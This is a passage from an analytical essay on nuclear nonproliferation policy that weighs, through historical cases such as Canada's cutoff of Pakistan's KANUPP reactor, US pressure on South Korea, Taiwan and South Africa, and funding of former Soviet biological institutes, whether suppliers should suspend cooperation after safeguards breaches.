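Canada ended its cooperation with Pakistan more completely. Canadian General Electric had built the Karachi Nuclear Power Plant (KANUPP), which started up in 1971. Pakistan had promised to use the plant's plutonium only for peaceful purposes, and a 1969 agreement between Canada, Pakistan and the IAEA had placed the reactor under safeguards.

After India's nuclear test, Canada made further demands of Pakistan. Mian (2000), in *Some issues associated with Pakistan's Karachi Nuclear Power Plant (KANUPP)*, lists them: a promise not to develop any nuclear explosive, Canadian approval of reprocessing, and additional IAEA safeguards at the plant. The talks went badly, and when Canada announced its full-scope safeguards rule in December 1976, Pakistan would not accept it. Canada then stopped sending Pakistan fuel, spare parts and technical help.

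Canada cut off supply as a precaution because of this refusal. It had not shown that Pakistan had diverted anything from KANUPP or broken any promise about the plant. Pakistan had started a weapons programme in 1972, which makes Canada's caution look sensible in hindsight.

The IAEA kept its role at the KANUPP reactor after the Canadians left, but the cutoff damaged its work because Pakistan started making its own fuel. KANUPP runs on natural uranium, which needs no enrichment, so Pakistan could replace Canadian fuel far more easily than India could replace the enriched uranium for Tarapur. Pakistan built a fuel factory in 1977, made a test bundle of fuel in 1978 and began loading its own fuel in 1980.

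While all of Pakistan's fuel came from abroad, the inspectors knew how many bundles to account for. If Canada had delivered 1,000, they had to find 1,000 in the store, in the reactor or among the used fuel. Once Pakistan could make bundles itself, it might load extra ones, remove them later with plutonium inside, and still account for all 1,000 declared bundles.

In late 1981 the IAEA's director general told the agency's board that he could no longer certify that nobody had diverted used fuel from KANUPP. His statement was not a finding that Pakistan had diverted anything. A newspaper report that December, *Diversion of Nuclear Fuel for Arms May Go Undetected U.S. Admits* (1981), described the warning more mildly, as a risk that the agency might soon be unable to account for all of Pakistan's material.

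The IAEA asked to move its cameras and install electronic counters for fuel bundles. Pakistan agreed to part of this. In early 1983, after more negotiation and more equipment, the IAEA was again able to certify that there was no diversion.

A counter cannot show what passed before it was installed, so the assurance for 1980 to 1982 was probably weaker. Little plutonium may have been at risk while the inspectors could not vouch for the plant, because the reactor hardly ran. Its energy availability, the share of its maximum output that it was able to produce, averaged about 43 percent from 1973 to 1976. From 1979 to 1982 it averaged about 8 percent, according to the IAEA figures that Mian reproduces.

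KANUPP supports a limited version of premise 5, since the inspectors stayed but for a time could not answer the most important question. The case also fits another warning in the State Department's fact sheet on Tarapur, that a cutoff would encourage people who wanted a complete fuel industry independent of foreign suppliers and international safeguards.

However, Canada's decision may only have hastened the problem, since Pakistan would probably have made its own fuel eventually. Pakistan had already ordered a $3.5 million fuel factory from Canada, but Canada cancelled the deal along with everything else. If Canada had supplied the factory, it would at least have known what the factory could produce, and it could have made inspection a condition of the sale.

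This case counts against Premise 4. Canada could learn that the IAEA had a problem without having engineers in Karachi, because the director general reported it to a board made up of governments. The loss of Canadian staff and spare parts seems to have mattered more for running the reactor, which became one of the least productive in the world. In 1989 Pakistan joined an information exchange among operators of Canadian-designed reactors, and Canada later helped with a major effort to keep the ageing plant running.

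It is also hard to explain Pakistan's consent to the new equipment as something given in exchange for supply. Before 1976, Pakistan could have kept its Canadian fuel by agreeing to Canada's demands, which included additional IAEA safeguards at KANUPP. It accepted some additional safeguards after the fuel had stopped, and Canada did not resume deliveries in return. The most likely explanation is that the IAEA asked for less than Canada, which had wanted access to Pakistan's whole nuclear programme, including the secret part. The IAEA wanted better cameras and counters at a single reactor.

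## What continued supply contributes and what access reveals

A supplier may keep selling so that its staff or inspectors can stay, but the sales may also help the recipient's weapons programme. To decide whether to continue, the supplier has to estimate how much further supply would help the programme (premise 2) and how much harm the access would let the supplier prevent (premise 6).

### Direct and indirect help

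Supply contributes directly when the recipient uses the item, or something made with it, for a forbidden purpose, as India did with plutonium from its Canadian reactor. Much smaller goods can also contribute directly. *The Nuclear Marketplace and Grand Strategy*, Fuhrmann's 2008 dissertation, gives the example of the lithotripter, a hospital machine that breaks up kidney stones. It needs a high-precision electronic switch that can also trigger a nuclear weapon. In 1998 Iraq, which could still import medical equipment under a UN embargo, bought several lithotripters and ordered 120 extra switches as "spare parts". Germany authorised the export of the machines, but the extra switches never arrived. The order itself was a useful warning, because it was for far more switches than the machines were likely to need.

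Indirect help leaves a recipient better able to build weapons even if the recipient diverts nothing. The Soviet Union trained more than 300 North Korean nuclear scientists and finished a research reactor at Yongbyon in 1965. Fuhrmann argues that this gave North Korea knowledge that helped it build another installation in the 1980s, which produced the plutonium for its 2006 nuclear test. Seals and cameras on the Soviet reactor could not have detected this contribution. Money can also help indirectly. If aid pays for civilian work that a government would have funded anyway, the government can spend its own money on other things.

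A supplier that suspends cooperation after twenty years cannot take back the training it has provided, so the recipient keeps its engineers and loses only future assistance. Premise 2 is therefore about the next delivery, which might be another year's fuel for a power station or the missing part of a reprocessing plant.

### Studies of civilian nuclear assistance

In *Spreading Temptation*, Fuhrmann (2009) used data on more than 2,000 bilateral civilian nuclear cooperation agreements signed between 1950 and 2000. He found that countries receiving peaceful assistance were more likely to start weapons programmes and to build a bomb, especially if they faced security threats. He included help that suppliers often consider harmless, such as training scientists, and concluded, "'Proliferation-proof' nuclear assistance does not exist."

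In his dissertation, Fuhrmann treated each country in each year as one observation and counted the agreements it had signed so far that entitled it to nuclear technology, materials or knowledge. He used Cox regression, a method for studying how long something takes to happen, to test whether a larger count made a country more likely to start a weapons programme. He dropped each country from the data once it had started a programme, so that later agreements could not appear as a cause. Historians disagree about when some programmes began, so he repeated the analysis with a second list of dates.

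A count of agreements is a crude measure of help, since a training course and a reactor can each count as one. Germany, Japan, Italy, Belgium and the Netherlands are all among Fuhrmann's top ten recipients, and none pursued nuclear weapons in the period he studied. So even if the average effect he reports is real, a long list of agreements is weak evidence that a particular recipient will pursue weapons.

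*Correspondence* (Bluth, Kroenig and colleagues, 2010) responded to Fuhrmann's article. Kroenig's own research had linked proliferation to a narrower category of help: according to Fuhrmann's dissertation, Kroenig found that 12 countries that had received "sensitive" assistance were more likely to acquire nuclear weapons. One of them was Israel, which secretly built a reactor and a reprocessing plant with French help. If only sensitive help is dangerous, a supplier can withhold it and continue delivering ordinary fuel, but if Fuhrmann is right, ordinary cooperation is risky too.

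*Talking Peace, Making Weapons* (Brown and Kaplow 2014) examined the IAEA's own Technical Cooperation programme, a source of help that earlier studies had left out. According to Miller's *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation* (2017), the study found that states that received the agency's technical aid on the nuclear fuel cycle were more likely to pursue or acquire nuclear weapons. The fuel cycle runs from uranium mining to the treatment of used fuel, so it includes the two technologies that produce bomb material. However, a government that already wanted a bomb would have good reason to ask for this kind of aid.

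Miller's own results are more reassuring. He used yearly data from 1954 to 2000 to compare countries with a power reactor operating or under construction to countries without one. Those with reactors were not significantly more likely to pursue nuclear weapons. Among countries that already had a weapons programme, those with reactors were not significantly more likely to get the bomb.

Miller's lists, which run to 2009, include 28 countries that had nuclear energy programmes and never pursued weapons. Seventeen countries pursued weapons after 1954, but only five of them (Argentina, Brazil, India, Iran and Pakistan) had started an energy programme first. So of the 33 countries that took up nuclear energy before any pursuit of weapons, about 15 percent later pursued them. Miller doubts that Iran belongs among the five, because work on its first power reactor had stopped by the time its weapons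 programme began.

With so few cases, a result that is not statistically significant cannot rule out a moderate effect. Miller and Fuhrmann also measured different things. Fuhrmann's measure covers research reactors and training, while a research reactor such as India's CIRUS does not make a country a nuclear energy state in Miller's data. Both could be right if research assistance teaches useful skills and power stations attract scrutiny.

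Hymans (2011) goes further than Miller and argues that civil cooperation may often seriously hamper the growth of developing countries' weapons capacity. If he is right, premise 2 could be the wrong way round for some recipients.

### Why selection makes causation hard to show

In *Taking a Walk on the Supply Side*, Fuhrmann (2009) found very little sign that nonproliferation norms guided suppliers' choice of customers. In his dissertation, he found that suppliers favoured allies and countries that shared an enemy with them. Countries already pursuing nuclear weapons were more likely to receive nuclear technology, and countries that had legally renounced such weapons were less likely to.

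A country with a dangerous enemy is therefore more likely to receive help, and it also has a stronger reason to want a bomb. This alone could produce a link between receiving help and starting a weapons programme. Suppose there are 200 countries, half of them under serious threat. Twenty percent of the threatened countries and 5 percent of the safe ones will start weapons programmes, whether or not anyone helps them. If suppliers help 80 threatened countries and 20 safe ones, 17 of the 100 countries with help will start programmes, compared with 8 of the 100 without, so help will appear to double the risk even though it has no effect.

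Researchers can reduce this problem by comparing countries that face similar threats, but they cannot observe a government's private intentions. A government that has secretly decided to build a bomb may sign cooperation agreements to get the technology. In Iraq's case, the interpretation depends on when its weapons programme is assumed to have begun. One of the two lists Fuhrmann used dates the programme from 1973 and the other from 1982. France agreed to nuclear cooperation with Iraq in 1974. If the programme began in 1982, French help came first and may have tempted Iraq to seek a bomb, but if it began in 1973, Iraq was already seeking one when it made the deal.

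Selection can also hide a real danger. If suppliers sell power reactors mainly to governments that have accepted inspections and seem trustworthy, countries with reactors will look safe in the data, even if the reactors make a bomb easier to build. This could partly explain why Miller found so little difference.

Premise 2 is therefore plausible but unproven as a general rule. The evidence is more worrying for training and sensitive technology than for power stations. None of these studies compares suppliers that suspended cooperation after a breach with suppliers that continued it. A supplier deciding whether to suspend has to ask what the particular item would let the recipient do and whether the recipient could get it elsewhere.

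### What visits to Soviet biological institutes revealed

Trade can also expose a weapons programme. Miller points out that regular purchases from foreign firms give intelligence services more opportunities to collect information, as do reactors and scientists they can monitor. In the 1970s Brazil, Iran, Pakistan, South Korea and Taiwan all tried to buy enrichment or reprocessing technology, openly justifying it as part of their energy programmes. In every case, the United States at least partly succeeded in blocking the exports or tightening the safeguards.

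Countries that hid their work had more success. In 1983 the CIA found no identifiable weapons programme in Iraq and thought Iraq could build a bomb by the 1990s only if it soon got a large foreign reactor. Iraq instead acquired enrichment technology largely unnoticed, and it was probably only a few years from a crude weapon when the 1990–91 Gulf War ended its programme. But this comparison probably exaggerates the benefit of trade, because a government that cares most about secrecy will avoid foreign suppliers.

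American dealings with the former Soviet biological weapons institutes show more closely what access can reveal. The Soviet Union signed the 1972 Biological and Toxin Weapons Convention, which bans the production and stockpiling of biological weapons, and then secretly built the world's largest programme to make them. The convention has no verification provisions, so the United States had no equivalent of IAEA inspectors. Russia renounced the programme in 1992 and then accepted some inspections of nonmilitary sites under an arrangement with the United States and Britain, but halted them in 1994.

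That year the United States began paying the institutes' scientists to do joint civilian research, because it feared that poverty would drive them to sell their skills and wanted the institutes to become more open. *Biological Weapons* (2000), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), the auditing agency of the US Congress, describes senior scientists earning $40 to $80 a month. The biological projects received about $20 million from 1994 to 1999, a small part of a wider effort that also covered nuclear, chemical and missile experts. GAO later reported that the United States had appropriated $227 million to two science centres for the wider effort since 1994.

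The money gave Americans some access to more than 30 of about 50 institutes, including 15 of the 20 Russian ones the State Department considered most important. US project officials said they could not have got this access otherwise. GAO's staff visited six institutes in December 1999, toured the buildings connected with American projects and took photographs. At Vector, a virology centre that holds one of the world's two authorised smallpox stocks, they saw a large chamber for testing how germs spread through the air. Defense Department officials told them nobody had used Vector's chambers in years.

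In January 2000 the Defense Department told Congress that access had given it "high confidence" that institutes such as Vector were not working on offensive weapons. But Russia still refused entry to at least four institutes under its Ministry of Defence, where US officials feared that offensive research might be continuing. The generals who had run the Soviet weapons programme now ran Russia's military biological work.

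A recipient that can choose which buildings to show visitors will probably show the harmless ones. The visits gave good evidence about the buildings Americans entered, weaker evidence about the rest of those institutes, and almost none about the closed military sites.

Premise 6 also requires the supplier to prevent something, and the best example comes from Kazakhstan. The United States spent $4 million on dismantling the world's largest anthrax production plant, at Stepnogorsk, with the Kazakh government's help. The United States hoped to do similar work in Russia, but by early 2000 Russia had not signed the necessary agreement. Access was much more useful where the host government also wanted the plant dismantled.

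American officials also credited the grants with keeping Iran and others away from Russian expertise. Officials at three of the six institutes GAO visited said countries of concern had proposed questionable research, and that they had refused because of a pledge made in return for American money. Their institutes depended on the grants, so they had an interest in saying this. The US government said it had evidence of this effect at 15 or more institutes, but the evidence was classified. GAO's *Weapons of Mass Destruction*, later testimony on US aid to secure Soviet weapons and employ their makers, said the benefits were hard to demonstrate because Russia limited access and scientists' motives were difficult to judge.

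Some of the Americans' gains were informal. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Preventing Proliferation of Biological Weapons* (2002), participants thought the working relationships they had formed might do a lot to prevent proliferation. A scientist who knows an American colleague well may mention a suspicious offer that inspectors would not find in the files.

### The risks of funding the institutes

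GAO warned that the grants might sustain the institutes' ability to make weapons, keep scientists' weapons skills up to date, or pay for offensive research. State and Defense Department officials agreed that long-term support might help preserve those abilities. The former deputy chief of Biopreparat, which had run many of the institutes, believed that its leaders tolerated foreign funding because it kept the institutes intact when Russia could not pay for them.

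GAO also noted that American grants might let Russia move its own money to institutes that foreigners could not enter. A grant could do this only if Russia would have paid the scientists' salaries without it. Otherwise, the grant kept together a team that might have dispersed. Russia had severely cut the budgets of the institutes that received grants (one budget fell from about $25 million in 1991 to $2.5 million in 1999), so the larger risk was probably that the grants preserved weapons expertise.

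The United States tried to control these risks. It reviewed each proposal for possible military uses, and the science centre in Moscow paid scientists through their own bank accounts so that institutes could not divert the money. Foreign collaborators usually met the project leaders at least once a year. For the most sensitive research, the Defense Department wanted American scientists to work in the same laboratories as the Russians, at about $250,000 a year each, and said it would not fund those projects until Russia agreed. But even an American scientist in the laboratory could not stop a Russian colleague from later using the same skills at a closed military site.

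The departments running the programme accepted these risks because they thought abandoning the institutes would be more dangerous. Disarmament Diplomacy reports that Floyd Spence, chairman of the House Armed Services Committee, was more cautious and warned of unintended consequences for national security.

### Knowingly helping

Some objections to continued supply do not depend on how much it adds. Suppose a supplier learns that a recipient is making bombs with plutonium from a reactor it fuels, and that another country will provide the fuel if it stops. Its deliveries may then make no difference to how many bombs exist. Many people would still say that it shares the blame, just as a getaway driver is guilty even if the robbers could have hired someone else. Similarly, the NPT forbids the five recognised nuclear-weapon states to assist other states in any way to make nuclear weapons, with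 no exception for help that another supplier would have given.

People who judge a supplier only by its effect on the number of bombs would reject this. Their argument is strong when the supplier can stop a larger weapons programme by continuing to cooperate, but weak when cooperation only lets it observe the programme.

Access can make a supplier complicit because it provides the knowledge that complicity requires. A supplier that unknowingly supports a weapons programme may have been careless, but once its inspectors find the programme, it can no longer plead ignorance. The American departments had not reached that point with the biological institutes, because they knew only that their grants might help a weapons programme. A supplier could decide to continue while it only suspects a programme and stop once it has proof. But it might then avoid looking for proof, as the State Department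 arguably did when it declined to say whose heavy water had gone into India's device.

### What access is worth

The following example combines these considerations using invented numbers. Suppose there is a 0.3 chance that the recipient is diverting material without the supplier's knowledge. The supplier has a 0.6 chance of detecting the diversion within a year if it keeps its access, and a 0.2 chance if it relies on intelligence alone. If it detects the diversion and acts, it averts a loss of 100.

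Access raises the chance of detection by 0.4, so it is worth 0.3 × 0.4 × 100 = 12. If a year of further supply does harm of 5, the supplier gains 7 by continuing, before it counts the damage that its tolerance does to deterrence. Continuing is the better choice only while that damage stays below 7. The result changes quickly with the assumptions:

| Assumption | Value of access | Continuing is better if damage to deterrence is |
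|---|---|---|
| The original numbers | 12 | Below 7 |
| The supplier would act on only half of its findings | 6 | Below 1 |
| Half of any diversion would happen at sites that visitors cannot enter | 6 | Below 1 |
| Some inspectors stay after suspension, so detection falls only to 0.5 | 3 | Never |
| The supplier would not act on its findings | 0 | Never |

The row in which some inspectors stay resembles Tarapur, where IAEA inspections continued after American deliveries ended. The supplier in that row would give up 5 for access worth only 3, because after a suspension it could still see most of what it wanted to see.

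The case for continuing also weakens over time. Over three years, the chance of detecting a diversion rises to about 0.94 with access and 0.49 without it, so access is worth about 13. Three years of deliveries do harm of up to 15, or somewhat less if the supplier discovers a diversion and stops early. Most of the gain from continuing therefore disappears, although access would be worth more if finding a diversion early prevented a larger loss than finding it late.

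Greater suspicion does not necessarily favour continuing either, because it can raise both the value of access and the expected harm from supply. If the chance of diversion doubles to 0.6, access is worth 24. But if supply does harm only when the recipient is diverting, the expected harm doubles from 5 to 10.

The supplier's willingness to act on its findings may be the hardest number to estimate honestly, because the supplier must predict its own behaviour. With the original numbers, it must act on at least 42 percent of its findings for access to offset the harm from supply, even if tolerating the breach does not weaken deterrence. If Gilinsky was right to doubt that the United States would act on what it learned at Tarapur, US access there was worth very little, however much the inspectors saw.

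## When the threat of a cutoff changes behaviour

A supplier can respond to a breach by cutting off supply at once or by threatening to do so unless the recipient meets stated conditions. If the threat works, the breach ends while deliveries and inspections continue, which is better for the supplier than either suspending supply or ignoring the breach.

### Leverage and its conditions

Leverage is a supplier's ability to change a recipient's behaviour by threatening to withhold something the recipient cannot easily replace. It depends on what the recipient can still keep or regain by complying. Ending fuel deliveries permanently may punish the recipient severely, but it leaves the supplier with no leverage because the recipient cannot restore the deliveries by making concessions.

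Suppose continued supply is worth V to the recipient, over and above the best substitute it could find, and meeting the supplier's demand would cost it C. The recipient expects to lose supply with probability p if it defies the supplier and with probability q if it complies. If it cares about nothing else, it should comply when

(p − q) × V > C

With V at 100, C at 40, p at 0.8 and q at 0.1, complying saves the recipient an expected 70, which is more than C, so it gives in. If the supplier makes its threat certain in a way that also convinces the recipient that it will probably lose supply even if it complies (p = 1, q = 0.7), complying saves only 30. That is less than C, so the recipient holds out even though the threat is more believable. The same calculation applies after a suspension, with p and q as the chances that supply stays off.

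V is high when the recipient depends on the supply and has nowhere else to get it. Miller quotes a US government study, finished five days after India's 1974 test, which argued that "dependence on external supply" would help the United States keep its influence over foreign nuclear programmes. Most power reactors run on enriched uranium in specially made fuel rods. When Miller wrote in 2017, 31 countries had working nuclear power programmes but only 12 made such rods, and 11 of those belonged to the Nuclear Suppliers Group. Still, a recipient may need only one other willing supplier, as when France took over supplying Tarapur.

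C depends on the demand. It is fairly low if the recipient has to cancel an unbuilt plant, but it may exceed the value of any amount of reactor fuel if the recipient has to give up a bomb that it thinks it needs for survival. And q stays low only if the recipient believes that supply will continue, or resume, once it complies.

### The assurance dilemma

*The Art of Coercion* (Pauly, 2025) argues that scholars and governments have worried too much about whether threats are believable and too little about what a target expects to happen if it gives in. A target that expects punishment either way has no reason to comply. Pauly's "assurance dilemma" is that strengthening a threat often weakens the promise not to punish a target that complies. For example, a president can make a sanctions threat more convincing by having the legislature write it into law, but may then be unable to lift the sanctions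 alone.

Some targets suspect that the other side wants to hurt them whatever they do. But Pauly also explains how a sincere government can end up punishing a target that complied. The government may have tied several demands to the same sanctions, so meeting one brings no relief. Its allies or its own legislature may be able to punish the target independently. Or the concession may reveal previously unknown wrongdoing and lead to new demands. This last fear applies directly to inspections, because a government that lets inspectors in may be showing them the evidence against it.

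He suggests a remedy for each problem. The threatening government can attach a separate penalty to each demand, keep control of anyone who might spoil the deal, and show the target how much it already knows.

Pauly tests the idea on South Africa, Iraq, Libya and Iran. Iraq destroyed its weapons programmes after the 1991 Gulf War and admitted inspectors, but it never gave a full account of what it had done. Saddam Hussein came to think that nothing would get the sanctions lifted, and told his advisers that Iraq could have "sanctions with inspectors or sanctions without inspectors". American and British officials privately shared intelligence with Libya from inside the black-market network that had supplied it, so that Muammar Qaddafi could see that he would reveal little by confessing. He gave up his nuclear programme in 2003. In the talks that led to the 2015 agreement with Iran, the United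 States separated the nuclear question from its complaints about Iranian missiles and foreign policy.

Neither of those assurances lasted. American and British air power helped topple Qaddafi in 2011, and the United States left the Iran agreement in 2018. Pauly responds that an assurance need not be perfect, only good enough for the target to risk relying on it. But the next government to consider taking that risk will know what happened to Libya and Iran.

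Pauly counts 21 attempts by governments to stop nuclear programmes with economic or military threats, 15 of which (71 percent) won some concession from the target. That is about twice the usual success rate for coercion. The count is generous because it includes any nuclear concession, however brief, and by Pauly's dates five of the 15 did not last. It also combines threats to nuclear supply with threats of force and general sanctions, so it does not measure how well threatening a supply cutoff works by itself.

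### South Korea and the French reprocessing plant

South Korea began secret work on nuclear weapons in the early 1970s, when the United States was reducing its forces there. In 1975, South Korea signed a contract with a French company for a reprocessing plant. Because France was the seller, the United States could not stop the sale by withholding its own equipment.

Washington also threatened to withhold American government financing for South Korea's second power reactor unless Seoul dropped the French plant. The American ambassador warned that going ahead would endanger the whole partnership, including military ties, at a time when about 40,000 American troops were stationed in the country. Canada, which was negotiating to sell South Korea a heavy-water reactor, also wanted Seoul to drop the plant.

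South Korea cancelled the French reprocessing plant in January 1976. It had ratified the NPT in April 1975, after what Lanoszka (2018), in *Atomic Assurance*, describes as American strong-arming, and its full-scope safeguards agreement had taken effect that November. The NPT allows reprocessing under safeguards, so the plant would have been legal and inspectors could only have monitored it. The United States used its leverage to prevent its construction.

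Conditions for the threat to work were about as favourable as they could be. South Korea kept its reactors, its financing and its alliance, and gave up a plant that had not yet been built. Lanoszka adds that South Korea was an easy target because its weapons programme was at an early stage, and that the United States wanted to show it was serious about proliferation.

The pressure did not immediately end South Korea's safeguards violations. Lanoszka notes that they continued into the early 1980s, the time of the plutonium experiment South Korea admitted in 2004, and Pauly dates its concession only from 1981. In 1977, while President Carter was planning to withdraw all American ground troops from South Korea, a Korean nuclear scientist told the US ambassador that the way to prevent weapons work was to give South Korea the same nuclear protection as Japan. The ambassador was baffled, because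 South Korea already had it. But if South Koreans expected to lose American troops whatever they did, a threat to remove the troops could not have influenced them much.

### Taiwan's two concessions

Taiwan was running a Canadian research reactor of the same type as India's CIRUS and building American power reactors that would need enriched fuel. It had joined the NPT but lost its IAEA membership after the government in Beijing took China's seat at the United Nations. The agency still inspected Taiwan's plants under an agreement that included the United States.

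In 1976 the United States suspected that Taiwan was preparing to separate plutonium, and warned that doing so would put nuclear cooperation at risk. That September Taiwan promised not to reprocess. American specialists visited early in 1977 and left with new suspicions, so Washington asked for more than a promise. Taiwan closed its reprocessing laboratory and temporarily shut down the research reactor. It also accepted further visits by American specialists, so the United States could make its own checks in addition to the IAEA's inspections.

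According to Pauly's dates, this concession lasted until 1981. In January 1988 Chang Hsien-yi, a senior official at Taiwan's nuclear research institute and a CIA informant, left for the United States. Washington then demanded that Taiwan close the research reactor permanently. Taiwan did so and gave up the heavy water the reactor needed. By then Taiwan was getting a large share of its electricity from American-built reactors, so it had much more to lose from a fuel cutoff than in 1977.

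Taiwan could break a promise in secret, but the 1988 concession was harder to reverse because the reactor could not run without heavy water. Taiwan is also a mixed case for premise 4, the claim that the supplier can see what its partner is doing only through the relationship. Being a supplier had given the United States unusual access, but it still needed an informant.

### South Africa's own enrichment plant

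Under a 1957 agreement, the United States supplied South Africa with a research reactor, Safari-1, which came under safeguards in 1965. South Africa was also secretly developing uranium enrichment. Its scientists had a method working in the laboratory by 1967 and finished the first stage of a pilot plant at the end of 1974. That year, Prime Minister John Vorster turned a study of explosives for mining into a weapons programme.

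The United States stopped supplying fuel for South Africa's Safari-1 reactor in 1975 and 1976, and would not refund what South Africa had already paid. The cutoff cannot have caused South Africa's decisions to enrich uranium and build a bomb, since both came earlier. It also did not take away anything the bomb required, because Safari-1 was under inspection and the bomb material was to come from an enrichment plant that was not.

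Threats clearly worked in one case, that of South Africa. In July 1977 Soviet satellites photographed a nuclear test site in the Kalahari Desert, and Moscow alerted Washington. The United States warned South Africa of serious consequences, and France threatened to withhold fuel from the power station at Koeberg. South Africa denied everything until American officials offered to show it photographs. It then called off a planned trial of its device. President Carter was asking only that South Africa not test, which it could do without confessing. He had written on a memo that the South Africans could lie about their plans to save face.

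The larger demand, that South Africa join the NPT and open all its plants, failed. South Africa was also under growing pressure over apartheid, and its leaders stopped believing that a nuclear concession would bring relief. Andre Buys, who later led a working group on nuclear strategy, recalled the reasoning: "If I have to take the punishment, I at least want to be guilty." The South African embassy in Washington reported in August 1977 that American policy had a momentum that would be hard to slow even if Carter changed his mind.

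South Africa had enough enriched uranium for its first device by November 1979 and eventually built six bombs. In 1986 Congress overrode President Reagan's veto and passed a single law that covered both nuclear trade and apartheid. An American envoy told the South African foreign minister, Pik Botha, that relief from the broader sanctions would depend on political reform. To separate the nuclear demand from the demand for reform, the United States would have had to offer the apartheid government economic relief for signing a nuclear treaty. Many Americans thought that would be wrong, even if it helped nonproliferation.

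Pauly's explanation fits what the South Africans said, but it may be incomplete. When Reagan met Botha in 1981, he made clear that he would not push for majority rule. Botha still refused to sign the NPT, saying that speculation about a South African bomb had value as a deterrent. This was not a fair test, because Reagan was also easing the nuclear pressure. But it suggests that South Africa wanted the bomb even without American pressure for majority rule, at a time when Cuban troops with Soviet weapons were fighting in Angola. Officials looking back on a weapons programme also have an interest in blaming it on foreign hostility.

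President F. W. de Klerk decided to dismantle the bombs in 1989. South Africa joined the NPT on 10 July 1991, and the United States lifted the sanctions in the 1986 law the same day. Pauly attributes the disarmament mainly to the end of apartheid rather than to US leverage. White leaders did not want to hand nuclear weapons to a Black-majority government, and the withdrawal of Cuban troops had made the country safer. The fuel cutoff probably achieved very little. At most it helped make the threats of 1977 believable, and it gave South Africa another reason to rely on itself.

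IAEA inspectors visited South Africa 22 times between 1991 and 1993. At first the country declared its weapons-grade uranium without admitting that it had made weapons, and the inspectors did not ask whether it had. "They never asked us, so we never had to lie," recalled Waldo Stumpf, who had headed the country's atomic energy corporation. The inspectors' tact made it easier for South Africa to open its plants. But the IAEA had to measure the contents of every waste drum, so it could not confirm until 2010 that no significant quantity of material was missing.

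### Why successful threats are hard to see

A list of sanctioned countries is a poor guide to whether threats work, because it omits governments that gave up the idea of a bomb for fear of sanctions. In *The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions*, Miller (2014) looked for such cases using a global sample of countries from 1950 to 2000, a new data set of US nonproliferation sanctions, and case studies of South Korea and Taiwan. Miller found that after Congress made the threat credible by writing sanctions into law in the late 1970s, sanctions deterred governments from starting new programmes but failed to halt those already under way.

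Suppose 20 governments want a bomb and 14 of them depend heavily on the United States. The threat of sanctions keeps all 14 from starting. The other six start anyway, the United States sanctions them, and one of them stops. Anyone who studies only the sanctions imposed will find a success rate of one in six, or 17 percent, although the threat and the sanctions together stopped 15 of the 20 governments.

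The broad trend fits this explanation. Nearly a dozen countries started weapons programmes between 1960 and 1980, but only a couple did in the decades after, according to *Nicholas Miller*, Brown University's profile of the scholar. However, it is hard to distinguish a government that the threat deterred from one that never wanted a bomb, and the fall in new programmes may have had other causes, such as the spread of the NPT.

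South Korea and Taiwan are not clear examples of a threat deterring a country from starting a nuclear weapons programme, because both had already started when the United States stopped them. In his doctoral thesis, *Hegemony and nuclear proliferation*, Miller (2014) allows that a threat can also halt a running programme if the government depends on the United States and had underestimated the risk of sanctions. Lanoszka doubts that other countries learned much from the two cases. The United States handled both quietly to avoid alarming China and Japan, and both governments later resumed suspicious work.

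Miller's finding is discouraging for a supplier that has just discovered a breach. The recipient knew the conditions and broke them, so it either did not expect a cutoff or did not fear one. A clear threat may still work if the recipient did not expect a cutoff, but if it did not fear one, the supplier probably needed to use its leverage before the breach.

The sellers matter as well. In *Proliferation and the Logic of the Nuclear Market* (2019), Eliza Gheorghe argues that nuclear technology spreads more easily when many suppliers compete and no cartel restrains them, because buyers can play them off against one another. The great powers try to prevent this, and she expects them to succeed most when one of them dominates the world and least when there are several, especially if they are rivals. In a roundtable on Miller's later book published by ISSF, a forum for security scholars, Julia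 MacDonald found his emphasis on American sanctions convincing, but she and Jayita Sarkar both thought he had neglected the supply side.

Gheorghe's argument helps to explain why American leverage worked on South Korea but not on India. Canada wanted the same thing from South Korea as the United States did, and France gave up its contract there. In India's case, France took over the fuel deliveries with Washington's agreement, so India never had to choose between receiving fuel and refusing full-scope safeguards.

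### Security dependence or nuclear supply

South Korea and Taiwan relied on the United States for protection as well as for reactors. The successes may therefore say more about alliances than about nuclear trade. Miller's measure of vulnerability combines economic and security dependence, and Bell et al. (2023) similarly credit American military, economic and civil nuclear power together. The cases themselves vary more:

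| Recipient | Nuclear supply at risk | Relied on the supplier for protection | Substitute | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| South Korea, 1975–76 | Reactor financing and technology | Yes | Partial | Cancelled the reprocessing plant |
| Taiwan, 1976–77 and 1988 | Reactor fuel and technology | Yes | Poor | Stopped reprocessing, later closed the reactor |
| South Africa, from 1975 | Reactor fuel | No | Own enrichment plant | Built six bombs |
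| India, from 1978 | Reactor fuel | No | France | Refused full-scope safeguards |
| Pakistan, 1976 (Canadian supply) | Fuel and spare parts | No | Own fuel factory | Refused full-scope safeguards |

Of the five recipients, only the two that relied on their supplier for protection gave way. The three that held out also had the best substitutes, so it is unclear from these cases which difference mattered more.

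Lanoszka thinks threatening to abandon an ally is a poor way to stop it from seeking nuclear weapons, because fear of abandonment is what makes allies want them, and the threat may strengthen that desire. He considers economic and technological dependence the best lever available. Pauly's work suggests a partial reply. If the threat is to leave only if the ally builds a bomb, the ally knows it can keep its protection by not building one. This reply fails if the ally expects to lose its protection anyway, as South Koreans had reason to in 1977.

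Taiwan offers some evidence for Lanoszka's view. Its defence treaty with the United States ended in 1980, and its first concession broke down soon afterwards. It made the larger concession in 1988, when it had no treaty to lose but depended on nuclear power more than ever. It still needed American weapons, however, so security was still a factor.

The United States therefore seems to have been able to threaten its allies with a cutoff of nuclear supply without frightening them into building bombs, while the value of American protection made defiance look reckless. Most suppliers can make the same threat but don't provide that protection. Canada, which had no army stationed in either country, made similar demands of South Korea and Pakistan in the same year. It succeeded in South Korea, where the United States was pressing for the same thing, and failed in Pakistan.

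## Whether tolerance encourages further violations

Premise 3 is that an unanswered breach weakens the condition for everyone, because the recipient may break its promise again and other governments may do the same. Both effects depend on what governments expect a supplier to do after it discovers a breach.

### What happens after detection

In January 1961 the American strategist Fred Iklé published "After Detection—What?" in *Foreign Affairs*. Governments were then discussing a ban on nuclear tests, and the debate was mostly about how to detect secret ones. Iklé pointed out that a government that expects inspectors to catch it may still cheat if it thinks it can "discourage, circumvent, or absorb our reaction". *Revisiting Fred Iklé's 1961 Question, "After Detection—What?"* (Roberts, 2001) summarises the responses Iklé considered.

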